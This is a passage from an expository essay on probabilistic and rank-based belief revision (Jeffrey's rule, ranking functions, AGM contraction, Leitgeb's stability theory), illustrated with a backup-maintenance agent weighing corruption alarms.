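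P′(H) = P(H | E₁) × P′(E₁) + P(H | E₂) × P′(E₂) + …

With only two propositions, E and not-E, the result is a weighted average of the credences the agent would have if it became certain of E and those it would have if it became certain of not-E. When one of the weights is 1, the rule reduces to ordinary conditionalization.

The formula follows from the laws of probability together with the rigidity condition, which keeps credences conditional on each member of the partition fixed:

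P′(H | Eᵢ) = P(H | Eᵢ), for every H and for every Eᵢ whose new probability is above 0

The usual defence of the condition is that an agent should not draw distinctions that neither its old beliefs nor the new evidence supports. A report about whether the backup is corrupt gives the agent no reason to change its credence that the tool is faulty given that the backup is corrupt. Rescorla stresses that this defence includes the causal claim that the experience affects the agent's other credences only through its new credences in the partition.

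Suppose the corruption report moves the maintenance agent's credence in not-B from 0.01 to 0.9. The table compares this with becoming certain of not-B.

| World | Start | Certain of not-B | Not-B at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and S | 0.98901 | 0 | 0.0999 |
| B and not-S | 0.00099 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| not-B and S | 0.00999 | 0.999 | 0.8991 |
| not-B and not-S | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |

In the last column, both worlds with an intact backup are still possible. If a test restore then moves the agent's credence in B back to 0.99, the agent returns exactly to its starting credences, just as an agent with finite ranks can reverse an update. Its credence in S stays at 0.999 throughout, which is surprising given that the agent had thought the report very unlikely. This happens because S was independent of B and the rigidity condition preserves that independence.

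Armendt and Skyrms constructed Dutch books against agents that plan to depart from Jeffrey's rule, so the rule has the same kind of support as ordinary conditionalization. But it only helps an agent avoid new certainties and can't remove old ones. If B already has probability 1, calculating P(H | not-B) involves dividing by 0, so the formula gives no answer. The rule also leaves open where the figure of 0.9 comes from.

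Rescorla instead cautions that scientists who use Bayesian methods almost always conditionalize on definite values, such as the measured speed of an asteroid, and could lose some of the successes of that practice if they replaced it entirely. Bradley (2005), in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, argues that rigidity can fail when a change of belief gives the agent grounds for changing its conditional beliefs too. He therefore regards both forms of conditioning as tools of judgment rather than valid rules of inference.

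### Virtual evidence

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed Bayesian networks, preferred to describe uncertain evidence by its strength, measured as a likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. The agent multiplies its old odds by the ratio to get its new odds. Pearl called such evidence "virtual evidence" because the agent can update using only the ratio, without a proposition describing what it observed.

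The maintenance agent began with odds of 1 to 99 on not-B and ended with odds of 9 to 1, an increase by a factor of 9 × 99, or 891. So the Jeffrey update in the table has the same effect as virtual evidence with a ratio of 891 to 1. The agent multiplies the probabilities of both worlds with a corrupt backup by 891 and then rescales all four probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Stating the ratio shows how strong a report the example assumed and separates the evidence from the agent's starting point. An agent that began with a credence of 0.5 in not-B would move to about 0.999 on the same report, whereas an instruction to set not-B to 0.9 would leave both agents at 0.9. If a second, independent report of the same strength arrives, setting not-B to 0.9 again changes nothing, but multiplying the odds by 891 again raises the original agent's credence to about 0.9999. With ratios, the order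 of the reports also makes no difference.

No finite likelihood ratio can move a credence between 0 and 1 to exactly 0 or 1, and no ratio can change a credence that is already 0 or 1. Suppose one agent has a credence of 0.999999 in B and another has a credence of 1. Three independent reports against B, each with a likelihood ratio of 891, lower the first agent's credence to about 0.001 but leave the second agent's at 1.

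### Other ways out

An agent could refuse to assign probability 0 or 1 to any claim that might turn out either way, a policy philosophers call regularity. The agent would also have to stop conditionalizing on such claims, since conditionalizing on a claim raises its probability to 1. Continuous quantities are also a problem for regularity. Suppose a backup job stopped at some exact moment in the last hour. At most ten moments can have a probability of 0.1 or more, at most a hundred can have 0.01 or more, and so on, so all the moments with positive probability can be put in a numbered list. An hour contains too many moments to list this way, so nearly all of them must have probability 0. Skyrms suggested giving them infinitely small probabilities instead, which means revising the standard theory.

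Abner Shimony defended regularity by pointing out that an agent with a credence of 1 in an uncertain claim will bet on that claim even when it might lose and cannot win. This does not worry Rescorla, since the agent is not guaranteed a loss, but it should worry the designer of the maintenance agent. If the agent's credence in B is 1, it gives no weight to the danger of wiping the only good copy, however valuable the data. Regularity is the easiest solution for an agent that considers four worlds, or any finite number, because such an agent can adopt it without infinitely small probabilities.

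The remaining proposals let an agent hold a certainty and later lose it. Popper functions, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, do this by taking conditional probability as basic. Koons (2025), in *Popper Functions*, lists six conditions that define them. The most important is the multiplication rule:

P[A and D | C] = P[A | D and C] × P[D | C]

In ordinary probability theory, we find P[A | D and C] by dividing P[A and D | C] by P[D | C], which is impossible when P[D | C] is 0. A Popper function gives P[A | D and C] a value even then. An agent can therefore be certain that the backup is intact (B) and still have a credence of 0.999 in S conditional on not-B, which it can use if it learns that the backup is corrupt.

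One drawback is that somebody must supply these extra numbers, because the multiplication rule does not determine them. If P[D | C] is 0, both sides of the rule are 0 whatever value P[A | D and C] has. Rescorla complains that most alternatives to the standard theory offer little help in calculating conditional probabilities. Repeated updating is also a problem. Suppose the agent learns not-B and adds not-B to every condition from then on. If it later learns B, its condition becomes the contradiction "B and not-B", on which a Popper function gives every proposition probability 1. To recover, the agent must go back to its original function, so it has to keep a copy.

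Andrei Kolmogorov conditioned on events of probability 0 in another way. He treated such an event as one answer to a question and fixed the conditional credences for all the answers together. Averaged over the answers, these must equal the agent's unconditional credences. For example, if the question is exactly when the backup job stopped, each answer has probability 0, but the averaging requirement determines how likely corruption is given nearly every stopping time. Rescorla calls updating by this method Kolmogorov conditionalization and shows that it can remove certainties.

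In one of Rescorla's examples, John takes a test for a disease that affects 2.5% of people. The test is right 95% of the time, whether or not the person has the disease. John reads that his result is positive, becomes certain of it, and raises his credence that he is ill to 19/58, or about 0.33. Then he rereads the report and sees that the result was negative. He can't use the ratio formula, because he now gives a negative result probability 0. Kolmogorov's theory lets him update, but on its own it allows any credence in the disease, because a negative result has no weight in the average. Rescorla therefore adds a rigidity condition that also covers events of probability 0. Under this condition, John keeps the conditional credences he had before he opened the report, and his credence that he is ill falls to 1/742.

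The method can also work when all the evidence is true. Rescorla imagines Pierre, a nineteenth-century Parisian bitten by a rabid dog. Pierre is certain that untreated rabies is fatal and gives probability 0 to an effective vaccine, so he becomes certain that he will soon die. A week later he learns of Louis Pasteur's vaccine and receives it. He already had a credence of 1/2 that he would die if he had rabies and received a vaccine, so his credence that he will die drops from 1 to 1/2. He can make this update only because he had a credence for a case to which he gave probability 0.

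Rescorla (2023), in *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, extends the Dutch book argument to this method, again allowing for misplaced certainty. He acknowledges three difficulties. Suitable conditional credences sometimes do not exist. When they do, there may be infinitely many sets to choose from. And in some unusual cases an agent that learns an event does not end up certain of it. For example, if an agent learns exactly which number someone drew at random between 0 and 1, the method permits it to keep its original credences, which give that number probability 0. Rescorla thinks the first and third difficulties seldom if ever arise in scientific practice.

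A more serious limit for the maintenance agent is that this method can remove a certainty only when the evidence had probability 0. The philosopher Timothy Williamson described someone who puts a red ball and a black ball into a bag and then draws a red ball 10,000 times in a row, replacing it each time. Williamson thought that this person should stop being certain of having put in a black ball. Rescorla replies that the draws may cast doubt on whether the black ball is still in the bag, but someone who really was certain of having put it there should stay certain of that. He adds that perhaps the person should not have been certain in the first place. That concession matters for an agent whose evidence usually consists of unlikely events rather than events of probability 0, because if the agent should not have been certain, it needed regularity from the start.

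Michael Titelbaum's Certainty-Loss Framework, from his book *Quitting Certainties* (2013), covers other ways to lose a certainty. An agent may forget something, or it may have been certain of a claim whose truth depends on when or where the agent is, such as "the backup is running now". The framework generalizes conditionalization so that an agent can lose certainties as well as gain them. But Titelbaum concedes that it does not satisfactorily handle an agent that becomes certain of something because of one piece of evidence and gives it up because of another. Rescorla explains that the modeller has to stipulate the agent's earlier certainty, so the model does not show why the first piece of evidence made the agent certain.

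Skyrms made a simpler suggestion, which was to give the agent a memory of its initial probabilities and a list of its evidence. When the agent decides that an item was a mistake, it deletes the item and conditionalizes the initial probabilities on the rest. This suits a machine that keeps logs, and it would let the maintenance agent withdraw not-B completely. But Skyrms did not say what should prompt a deletion, so the agent would need another rule for deciding when to distrust its evidence.

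### Radical probabilism

Jeffrey's "radical probabilism" goes further than his updating rule. According to Bradley, it denies that learning has an ideal, unbiased starting point and that a change of belief is justified only if it rests on learning something for certain. Jeffrey also did not think that rigidity always holds, since an agent may simply reconsider and change its credences, including its conditional ones. The Dutch book argument does not count against such a change, provided that the agent had no plan for how it would change its credences.

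Abram Demski has argued for this view in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents. His main reason is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows. Suppose the maintenance agent has had the backup script on file for months, then works through it line by line and realizes that it skips a directory. The agent should lose confidence in B, even though it has made no new observation. Standard probability theory cannot represent this change, because it requires an agent to give probability 1 to every logical truth from the start. In Levi's terms, the agent's performance has improved but its commitments have not changed, and a theory for real agents still has to cover that improvement.

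Radical probabilism forbids an agent from raising a credence from 0 and from changing its mind back and forth forever. If its credence in some claim keeps falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a bookie can buy tickets from it at the low price and sell them back at the high one, without end. Demski points out that an agent that conditionalizes can break the second rule. Suppose it considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that the probability of heads is 1/3 and that it is 2/3, and finds them equally likely. If the coin is fair, the numbers of heads and tails will be equal again and again. Each time, the agent returns to a credence of 1/2 in each hypothesis, and the next toss raises its credence in one of them to 2/3.

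A defender of conditionalization would answer that the agent should have included the hypothesis of a fair coin. That would fix the example, but Demski argues that the world is too large for any agent to include every hypothesis it might need.

The defender has a better answer to Jeffrey's claim that evidence is uncertain. The defender can always posit an underlying observation and condition on that. The maintenance agent needs to be certain only that a message reading "corrupt" arrived, not that the backup is corrupt. Suppose such a message has a probability of 0.891 if the backup is corrupt and 0.001 if it is intact. Then P(not-B | message) = 0.00891 / (0.00891 + 0.00099) = 0.9. Ordinary conditionalization gives the same credence in not-B as Jeffrey's rule, and later evidence can raise the probability of B again because the agent is permanently certain only of the message.

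For tool reports this is a good reply, and it is how most engineers would build the agent. It requires the agent to have probabilities in advance for every message it might receive, including the ways a message could go wrong. The reply works less well for the script. The agent could treat "my reasoning has just lowered my credence in B" as an observation, but to choose a likelihood ratio that produces the right result, it would already have to know how far to lower its credence. Conditionalization would then only record a change that the agent had worked out by other means.

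## Giving up a commitment on uncertain evidence

An agent often has to give up a commitment because of several weak signs, none of which would be enough alone. Suppose three monitors watch the server that stores last night's backup. One compares the backup's size with that of earlier backups, one counts disk errors, and one opens a random sample of files. Each raises an alarm for half of all corrupt backups and for 5% of intact ones, so an alarm is ten times as likely if the backup is corrupt. The monitors don't use the checking tool, so an alarm has no bearing on S, the belief that the tool works. Given the state of the backup, an alarm from one monitor also doesn't change the probability of an alarm from another. During the night, all three raise an alarm.

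### Three alarms, two calculations

An agent that uses probabilities conditionalizes on each alarm, R. Its new credence in B (the backup is intact) is P(R | B) × P(B) / P(R), and its new credence in not-B is P(R | not-B) × P(not-B) / P(R). Dividing one by the other cancels P(R) and gives the odds rule:

new odds on B = old odds on B × P(R | B) / P(R | not-B)

The fraction at the end is 0.05 / 0.5, or one tenth, so each alarm divides the odds on B by 10. The agent starts with a credence of 0.99 in B, which is odds of 99 to 1. The three alarms cut the odds to 9.9 to 1, then 0.99 to 1, then 0.099 to 1. A credence equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the agent's credence in B falls to 0.908, then 0.497, then 0.090.

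For ranks, Shenoy (1991) proposed a variant of the rule A→n whose input is the strength of the evidence. If the evidence counts against B with strength z, the agent does two things:

- It adds z to the rank of every world where B is true.
- It subtracts the lowest rank that results from every world, so that at least one world is at 0 again.

The general version covers any partition E₁, E₂ and so on. The evidence gives each member a number zᵢ, at least one of which is 0, and a world w in Eᵢ gets the rank

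κ′(w) = κ(w) + zᵢ − m, where m is the smallest of the sums zᵢ + κ(Eᵢ)

If one rank stands for a factor of ten, each alarm has strength 1. This scale matches B's starting firmness of 2 and odds of about 100 to 1. The first alarm raises the two worlds with an intact backup from 0 and 3 to 1 and 4, and leaves the two with a corrupt backup at 2 and 5. The lowest rank is now 1, and subtracting it from all four ranks gives 0, 3, 1 and 4. In the table, the two-sided rank of B is its firmness if the agent believes B and a negative number if the agent disbelieves B. The last column lists the worlds in the usual order, from "B and S" to "not-B and not-S".

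| | Credence in B | Odds on B | Two-sided rank of B | Ranks of the four worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.99 | 99 | 2 | 0, 3, 2, 5 |
| One alarm | 0.908 | 9.9 | 1 | 0, 3, 1, 4 |
| Two alarms | 0.497 | 0.99 | 0 | 0, 3, 0, 3 |
| Three alarms | 0.090 | 0.099 | −1 | 1, 4, 0, 3 |

Each alarm lowers the two-sided rank of B by exactly its strength, because subtracting the same number from every world's rank doesn't change the difference between the ranks of B and not-B. Each alarm also divides the odds of B by ten, which lowers their base-10 logarithm by 1, so the two series run in parallel. The logarithms are 1.996, 0.996, −0.004 and −1.004, almost the same as the ranks.

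Huber notes that one can define Spohn's rule and Shenoy's in terms of each other. In Spohn's notation, the inputs for the three alarms are B→1, B→0 and not-B→1. But these inputs differ even though the alarms are equally strong evidence, and the agent has to do Shenoy's calculation before it can specify any of them.

Both frameworks let an agent retract a commitment without becoming certain of the contrary. After the second alarm, the agent with ranks believes neither B nor not-B, and the agent with probabilities is close to even odds. After the third, both lean towards corruption, but further evidence can still reverse this. A successful test restore with strength 2 would raise the two-sided rank of B back to 1, and one with a likelihood ratio of 100 would raise the credence in B to about 0.908.

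The frameworks differ more at the first alarm. The chance of corruption has risen from 1% to about 9%, but the agent with ranks still believes B, though less firmly. If its rule for wiping the old disk depends only on whether it believes B, it will go ahead at about nine times the original risk. The agent with probabilities registers the risk, but its calculation doesn't determine when it should stop treating B as settled. It gives up B at the first alarm if its threshold for belief is 0.95, but not until the second if the threshold is 0.9.

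The results in the table hold only if the alarms are independent. In an example from Huber, one child has already confessed to drinking the last of the red wine, so a parent learns little when a younger child reports that there is none left. Likewise, if two of the monitors read the same disk log, an alarm from one may make an alarm from the other certain, whatever the state of the backup. The second alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and a strength of 0. An agent that counted such alarms at full strength could give up any belief by rereading one log enough times.

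### Contraction with ranks

AGM theory has an operation for giving up B, called contraction, but no rule for when evidence should trigger it. Under Shenoy's rule, an agent gives up B without adopting not-B when the strength of the evidence against B equals the firmness of B. The first two alarms together had this effect. The agent can also contract in one step by lowering the rank of not-B to 0, which gives the same ranks as the two alarms.

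The agent has nothing to choose in this operation, because the old ranks determine all the new ones. Rank 0 is the only rank that expresses no disbelief, and the distances among the worlds with a corrupt backup stay fixed. Suppose the agent ranks "intact" at 0, "corrupt" at 2 and "missing" at 4. When it gives up its belief in "intact", the ranks become 0, 0 and 2. It now has no opinion on whether the backup is intact or corrupt, but it still disbelieves that the backup is missing.

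The operation also satisfies the AGM postulates for contraction. It can add worlds to those at rank 0 but never removes any, so the agent gains no new beliefs. If not-B is already at rank 0, the agent does not believe B, and nothing changes. Contraction is therefore better described as lowering not-B to 0 than as B→0, which would make an agent that disbelieves B drop its belief in not-B.

Unfortunately, ranks also satisfy recovery, the disputed postulate that an agent regains its old beliefs when it adds back what it gave up. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone believes that George is a mass murderer, and therefore a criminal, then receives information that makes her give up the belief that he is a criminal. Later she learns that he is a shoplifter. Under recovery, she must again believe that he is a mass murderer. This happens with ranks because contraction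 changes her rank for "George is not a criminal" but preserves her conditional belief that if he is a criminal, he is a mass murderer. If the information also discredited the story of the murders, she has to weaken that conditional belief separately, because contraction by "criminal" leaves it unchanged.

Strict contraction may also be uncommon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection to the postulate that contraction adds no beliefs: people usually stop believing something because they have learned something else, which should then be among their beliefs. For example, when the maintenance agent gives up B after two alarms, it also comes to believe that two monitors raised an alarm. Contraction describes only the change in its opinion of the backup.

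### Contraction with probabilities

Probability theory has no equivalent of rank 0, so a designer has to decide what counts as giving up B. One option is to lower the credence in B to 0.5 by Jeffrey's rule. This leaves the credence in S at 0.999 and gives B and not-B equal credence, which looks like suspending judgment about B.

Lowering a credence to 0.5 looks like a less reasonable way to give up a belief when the agent gives up several. Suppose the agent looks after ten servers and believes that each has an intact backup. It discovers that all ten log entries behind these beliefs came from a test system, and lowers its credence in each to 0.5. If the backups are independent, its credence that all ten are intact is now 0.5^10, or about 0.001. The agent has become almost certain that at least one backup is corrupt, without any evidence of corruption. Ranks don't have this effect. If the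 agent held each belief with firmness 2, independently of the others, ten contractions bring every combination of intact and corrupt backups down to rank 0, and the agent has no opinion about whether all ten are intact.

Another option is to lower the credence in B just enough that the agent no longer believes it. If belief requires a credence above 0.95, the smallest sufficient change lowers the credence to exactly 0.95. This is closer to the AGM idea that an agent should lose as little as possible. But the agent would still accept odds of 19 to 1 on the backup, and the slightest evidence for B would make it believe B again. Credences of 0.8 and 0.3 are also too low for belief, and the instruction to give up B doesn't specify which credence to adopt.

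Neither number reflects what the agent still knows. If nine in ten backups on such servers are intact, an agent that loses its only specific evidence for B should return to a probability of about 0.9. Finding that figure requires knowing what else supports B, and contraction doesn't provide that information. Ranks have a milder version of the same problem, since an agent in this position might reasonably keep believing B with firmness 1 instead of lowering its firmness to 0.

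Gärdenfors proposed a third method, for beliefs with probability 1. The agent mixes its old credences, P, with the credences it would adopt on learning not-B, here written P*:

P⁻(X) = a × P(X) + (1 − a) × P*(X), with a between 0 and 1

An agent can weaken its commitment to B by mixing its current credences P with credences P* that rule B out, giving P weight a and P* weight 1 − a. If P(B) is 1 and a is 0.7, the new credence in B is 0.7. A mixture is a natural choice. *Updating with belief functions, ordinal conditional functions and possibility measures* (Dubois and Prade, 2013) cites a proof that weighted averaging is the only way to combine probability functions proposition by proposition and always get a probability function. But nothing determines the weight a. The agent also needs P* in advance, and conditionalization can't supply it when not-B has probability 0. When not-B has a positive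 probability, the agent can get P* by conditionalizing on not-B, and the mixture is a Jeffrey update that lowers the credence in B from P(B) to a × P(B).

### What blocks retraction

The alarms have no effect on an agent that starts out certain, whether it gives B probability 1 or not-B infinite rank. Dubois and Prade hold that conditioning makes sense only if the observation does not completely contradict what the agent already believes. Such certainty is reasonable for logical truths, but a backup can always turn out to be corrupt.

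Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a model in which an agent can lose its full beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he lets probabilities differ from 1 by an infinitesimal, a quantity above 0 but smaller than every positive real number. Full beliefs are those with a probability of 1 or infinitesimally less, and the agent changes them by Jeffrey's rule. For consistent inputs, the changes in its full beliefs are exactly AGM revisions. The agent gives up B if, for example, the input raises the probability of not-B directly to 0.5. The three alarms would not make it doubt B, because a thousand times an infinitesimal is still an infinitesimal. The same is true of any finite number of alarms with finite likelihood ratios.

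Both frameworks also require a number for the strength of the evidence, which has to come from outside the framework. Huber points out that Sophia may learn of rain from a forecaster she doesn't know, from a friend she trusts, or by looking out of the window. She comes to believe the same proposition in each case, but the number differs. For the monitors, a designer can estimate the likelihood ratio from past alarms if the logs include enough cases of corrupt backups.

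Whole-number ranks also force the designer to round the strength of evidence. Suppose an alarm is only three times as likely if the backup is corrupt as if it is intact. If one rank represents a factor of ten, the alarm's strength is just under half a rank. If the designer rounds this down to 0, such alarms never change the agent's beliefs, however many arrive, whereas with probabilistic updating five of them lower a credence of 0.99 to about 0.29. If the designer rounds it up to 1, three alarms are enough to make the agent disbelieve B. A finer unit reduces the error, but the designer must then rescale every starting rank.

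A designer who distrusts numbers can use comparisons. In what Hans Rott calls two-dimensional revision, the input is a requirement that one sentence be at least as entrenched as another. In Huber's example, Sophia sees the sun and learns to hold "it is not raining" at least as firmly as "forecasts are always right". She can comply by becoming more confident that it is not raining or less confident that forecasts are always right, so the comparison alone doesn't determine her new state.

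### When the order of reports matters

Suppose the maintenance agent starts again from ranks of 0, 3, 2 and 5 and receives two pieces of evidence. A corruption report from the checking tool leads it to accept "B and S are not both true" with firmness 1. A test restore leads it to accept B with firmness 1. The table shows the result.

| World | Start | Report, then restore | Restore, then report | Strengths, either order |
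|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and S | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B and not-S | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| not-B and S | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| not-B and not-S | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The agent ends up believing that the backup is intact if the report comes first, and that it is corrupt if the restore comes first. The result of Jeffrey's rule also depends on the order. If each piece of evidence sets the credence in its proposition to 0.9, the final credence in B is 0.9 in one order and about 0.11 in the other.

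The problem comes from describing evidence by the firmness of belief it produces. After the report, B has a two-sided rank of −1, so accepting B with firmness 1 raises its rank by 2. At the start, B already has firmness 2, so the same instruction lowers its rank by 1. A successful restore would then count as evidence against the backup, which is absurd.

The last column describes the evidence by its strength instead. The report supports "B and S are not both true" with strength 3, and the restore supports B with strength 2. These are the strengths the two instructions had when the report came first. The agent adds 3 to the rank of "B and S" and 2 to the ranks of both worlds with a corrupt backup, then subtracts the lowest rank from all of them. Addition gives the same total in any order, so the final ranks don't depend on which evidence comes first.

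In 1978 Hartry Field made the corresponding change to Jeffrey's rule by taking as input a factor for each member of the partition instead of its new probability. Huber describes Shenoy's rule as the counterpart of Field's. A Bayes factor is the new odds divided by the old odds. In 2002 Carl Wagner showed that Jeffrey updates give the same result in either order if each piece of evidence has the same Bayes factors whether it comes first or second. He also showed that this condition is necessary in a wide range of cases. In the example, the factors are about 810 for the report and 41 for the restore, and the final credence in B is 0.9 in both orders.

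Stating results is harmless when the propositions are independent. Hunter (2013) notes in *Parallel Belief Revision* that Spohn's rule then gives the same outcome in either order. For example, applying not-B→1 and not-S→1 to the starting ranks gives 2, 1, 1 and 0, whichever comes first.

Hunter also distinguishes between combining evidence from independent sources and adopting final ranks that a single source stipulates. These tasks are easy to confuse, but adding strengths suits only the first. Suppose a trusted operator tells the agent to end up believing with firmness 1 that the backup is intact, and with firmness 1 that B and S are not both true. None of the last three columns satisfies both conditions. The agent has to conclude that the tool is faulty, with only "B and not-S" at rank 0.

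Dubois and Prade object to symmetrical rules in general because these treat old and new information alike, whereas updating is supposed to change the old in light of the new. But giving priority to new information can go too far. They point out that if an observation assigns a probability to every world, Jeffrey's rule replaces the agent's old credences with the observation's. One such report would then erase a month of evidence about the server. If the agent has assessed the strength of each report properly, it has no reason to give one extra weight for arriving later.

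Timing does matter if the world has changed between messages. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. It should conclude that there is no magazine if it learns that there is a book, but not if it learns that someone has since put a book there. The suggested remedy is to attach a time to each sentence. A restore that succeeded at midnight supports "the backup was intact at midnight", and an alarm at three o'clock counts against "the backup was intact at three". With the times included, the agent can process the two messages in either order.

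### Rejecting a report, or accepting part of it

*Non-prioritized* revision is the general name for models, such as selective revision and semi-revision, that drop the AGM success postulate. *A semantic approach to non-prioritized belief revision* (2021) gives a simple motive: people don't always believe what they are told, so a model of how they revise their beliefs shouldn't always make them do so. Each of the main proposals puts something weaker in place of success:

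- In credibility-limited revision, the designer specifies a set of credible sentences. The agent revises by an input in the set and ignores any other, so it either believes the input or keeps its beliefs as they were.
- In selective revision, success holds only for the part of the input that the agent accepts.
- In semi-revision, the agent adds the input to its belief base and then restores consistency by dropping either the input or some older beliefs. It ends up consistent, but not necessarily convinced.

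The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this form of semi-revision needs a belief base because all contradictory belief sets are identical, so an agent using one could no longer tell which beliefs it had started with.

The three alarms show that these rules cannot accumulate evidence. Suppose each alarm reaches a credibility-limited agent as the sentence "the backup is corrupt". If the sentence is credible, the agent believes it after one alarm; otherwise, it ignores every alarm, however many there are. No choice of credible sentences makes the agent keep B at the first alarm, suspend judgment at the second and believe the backup is corrupt at the third, because rejecting an input doesn't change the agent's state.

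Improvement operators, which Konieczny and Pino Pérez proposed in 2008, make worlds where the input is true more plausible, even if the agent still doesn't believe the input afterward. A later input may then convince the agent when an earlier one didn't. But a plain plausibility order doesn't record how much more plausible one world is than another, so a step up in it may be a small increase in plausibility or a large one.

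With ranks or probabilities, the agent accepts that the alarm went off and adjusts its belief in B according to how strong the alarm is as evidence. Success therefore holds for the claim that the alarm went off, but not for the claim that the backup is corrupt. The agent in effect rejects the second claim after the first alarm, but that alarm still lowers the firmness of B from 2 to 1, and the next update starts from 1.

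Some proposals protect beliefs from removal as well. In shielded contraction, the agent can give up only sentences on a list of retractable ones. Leaving B off the list has much the same effect as giving not-B infinite rank, and it is just as dangerous in an agent that wipes disks. A designer who wants the agent to keep B through a few false alarms can instead give B a firmness of 6, so that the agent still believes B after five independent alarms and gives it up after a sixth.

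## Turning probabilities into beliefs, and ranks into probabilities

An agent with credences needs an acceptance rule, which determines its beliefs from its credences, to tell whether it still believes B (the backup is intact) after an alarm.

The strictest rule lets an agent believe only what has probability 1. Genin's *Full & Partial Belief* cites Gärdenfors's proof that an agent with this rule satisfies all the AGM postulates whenever it conditionalizes on evidence with a positive probability. But conditionalization never lowers a probability of 1, so the agent can't use it to give up a belief. A more useful rule has to let the agent believe things it isn't certain of.

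### The threshold rule and the lottery

Under the threshold rule, which philosophers also call the Lockean thesis, an agent believes a proposition if and only if its credence in it is at least some fixed number between 0.5 and 1. Suppose the threshold is 0.95, and the agent considers a fair lottery with 100 tickets, exactly one of which wins. Its credence that ticket 1 loses is 0.99, so it believes that ticket 1 loses. It believes the same about each of the other 99 tickets, and it also believes that one ticket wins. These 101 beliefs can't all be true. The same problem arises for any higher threshold below 1 if the lottery is large enough. With 1,000 tickets, for example, the credence that any given ticket loses is 0.999.

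Makinson's preface paradox (1965) raises the same problem without numbers. An author has checked every claim in a long book and believes each one, but also believes that the book, like most long books, contains a mistake. A maintenance agent is in the same position if it has checked 1,000 log entries and knows that its checks sometimes miss an error.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes several responses to the lottery paradox. Richard Jeffrey gave up plain belief and kept only credences. Others, including Henry Kyburg, who devised the paradox, concluded that an agent may believe two propositions without believing their conjunction. Thomas Kroedel proposed that a high credence only permits belief, and permission to believe each of two propositions doesn't imply permission to believe both.

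One could also make an exception for lotteries. John Pollock suggested that an agent should believe a highly probable proposition unless it belongs to a set of highly probable propositions that cannot all be true. Korb showed that this exception rules out belief in any uncertain proposition. Consider the statement "the backup is corrupt or ticket 1 loses", and the matching statement for every other ticket. Each has a probability of at least 0.99. Together with B, they imply that every ticket loses, although one must win. B therefore belongs to such a set, and the same argument applies to any other uncertain proposition.

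According to Genin, an agent with a threshold satisfies success, inclusion and extensionality when it conditionalizes. Inclusion holds because the credence in H given E is never higher than the credence in "if E, then H". Closure and consistency fail, as the lottery shows, and so does preservation. Suppose a restore has failed, and the agent has a credence of 0.6 that the key was wrong, 0.3 that the disk is damaged and 0.1 that the software has a bug. With a threshold of 0.8, it believes that the cause is not a bug. Then it learns that the key was right. A damaged disk is now the only alternative to a bug, and the agent's credence in it is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, so it stops believing that the cause is not a bug. This violates preservation, because what the agent learned contradicted none of its beliefs. But dropping the belief is sensible, because most of the agent's case against a bug depended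 on the key being wrong.

Shear and Fitelson found that low thresholds avoid this conflict. If the threshold is at most about 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio, the agent satisfies all six basic postulates whenever its new beliefs are consistent and closed under consequence. However, a threshold of 0.618 is low for a belief such as B.

### Leitgeb's stability theory

Under Hannes Leitgeb's stability rule, an agent believes a proposition only if its probability stays high as evidence arrives. A proposition X is stable if its probability remains above a threshold r (at least 0.5) conditional on any proposition that is consistent with X and has positive probability. The agent believes the strongest stable proposition and everything that follows from it. Delgrande, Lakemeyer and colleagues give a convenient test for r = 0.5 in *Belief Revision in a Probabilistic Setting* (2025): X is stable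 if each world in X is more probable than all the worlds outside X combined.

In the maintenance agent's starting state, "B and S" has probability 0.98901 and the other three worlds share 0.01099, so "B and S" is stable and the agent believes it. The next larger stable set adds "not-B and S", and the one after that adds "B and not-S". The stable sets thus put the worlds in the same order as the agent's ranks of 0, 2, 3 and 5.

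In the lottery, the agent can't believe that ticket 1 loses, because every ticket is equally likely to win. The rule therefore leaves it without an opinion on any ticket. Lara Buchak has argued that statistics alone don't justify belief, however high the credence. If she is right, this verdict is correct. In her example, a bus has hit a parked car at night in an area where the blue bus company runs 90% of the buses. It would be wrong to believe on that basis that the bus was blue, though a witness who is 90% reliable could justify the belief.

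The rule is harder to defend in an example from Kelly and Lin. A doctor gives her patient a probability of 1/2 of surviving exactly one month, 1/4 of surviving exactly two, 1/8 of surviving exactly three, and so on. Her credence that he will die within a year is above 0.999. But surviving exactly n months is always as probable as surviving longer than n months, so no cut-off passes the test, and the rule doesn't let her believe that he will die within any given time. If she moved a little probability from the third month to the first, "exactly one month" would become stable at r = 0.5, and she would believe it with a credence barely above 1/2.

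The agent's beliefs also depend on how finely it divides the possibilities. If the only question is whether ticket 1 wins, the two answers have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99, and the agent can believe that ticket 1 loses.

An agent that conditionalizes and then reapplies the stability rule satisfies five of the six basic postulates but violates inclusion. Suppose its credences in the three causes of the failed restore are 0.4 for the key, 0.3 for the disk and 0.3 for a bug. No narrower set of causes is stable, so it has no opinion about which one was responsible. Once it rules out a bug, the key is the more probable of the two remaining causes, so at r = 0.5 the agent believes that the key was wrong. Inclusion allows it to believe only that the cause was the key or the disk.

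Leitgeb's stable sets can also serve as the nested spheres in Grove's model, which gives a form of revision that satisfies all the AGM postulates. But this revision can produce different beliefs from conditionalization. In an example from Delgrande and colleagues, an agent considers whether a patient has arthritis, a sore back or swollen fingers, and at first believes that the patient has none of them. If the agent learns that the patient has a sore back and moves to the next stable set, it leaves open whether the patient has arthritis. If it instead conditionalizes and reapplies the stability rule, it believes that the patient doesn't have arthritis, because the world with only a sore back now has a probability of about 0.52.

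### Lin and Kelly's odds rule

Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly start from a question with a list of exclusive answers, such as the possible causes of the failed restore. The agent rules out an answer if some other answer is more than t times as probable, where t is a fixed number above 1. It believes that one of the remaining answers is true.

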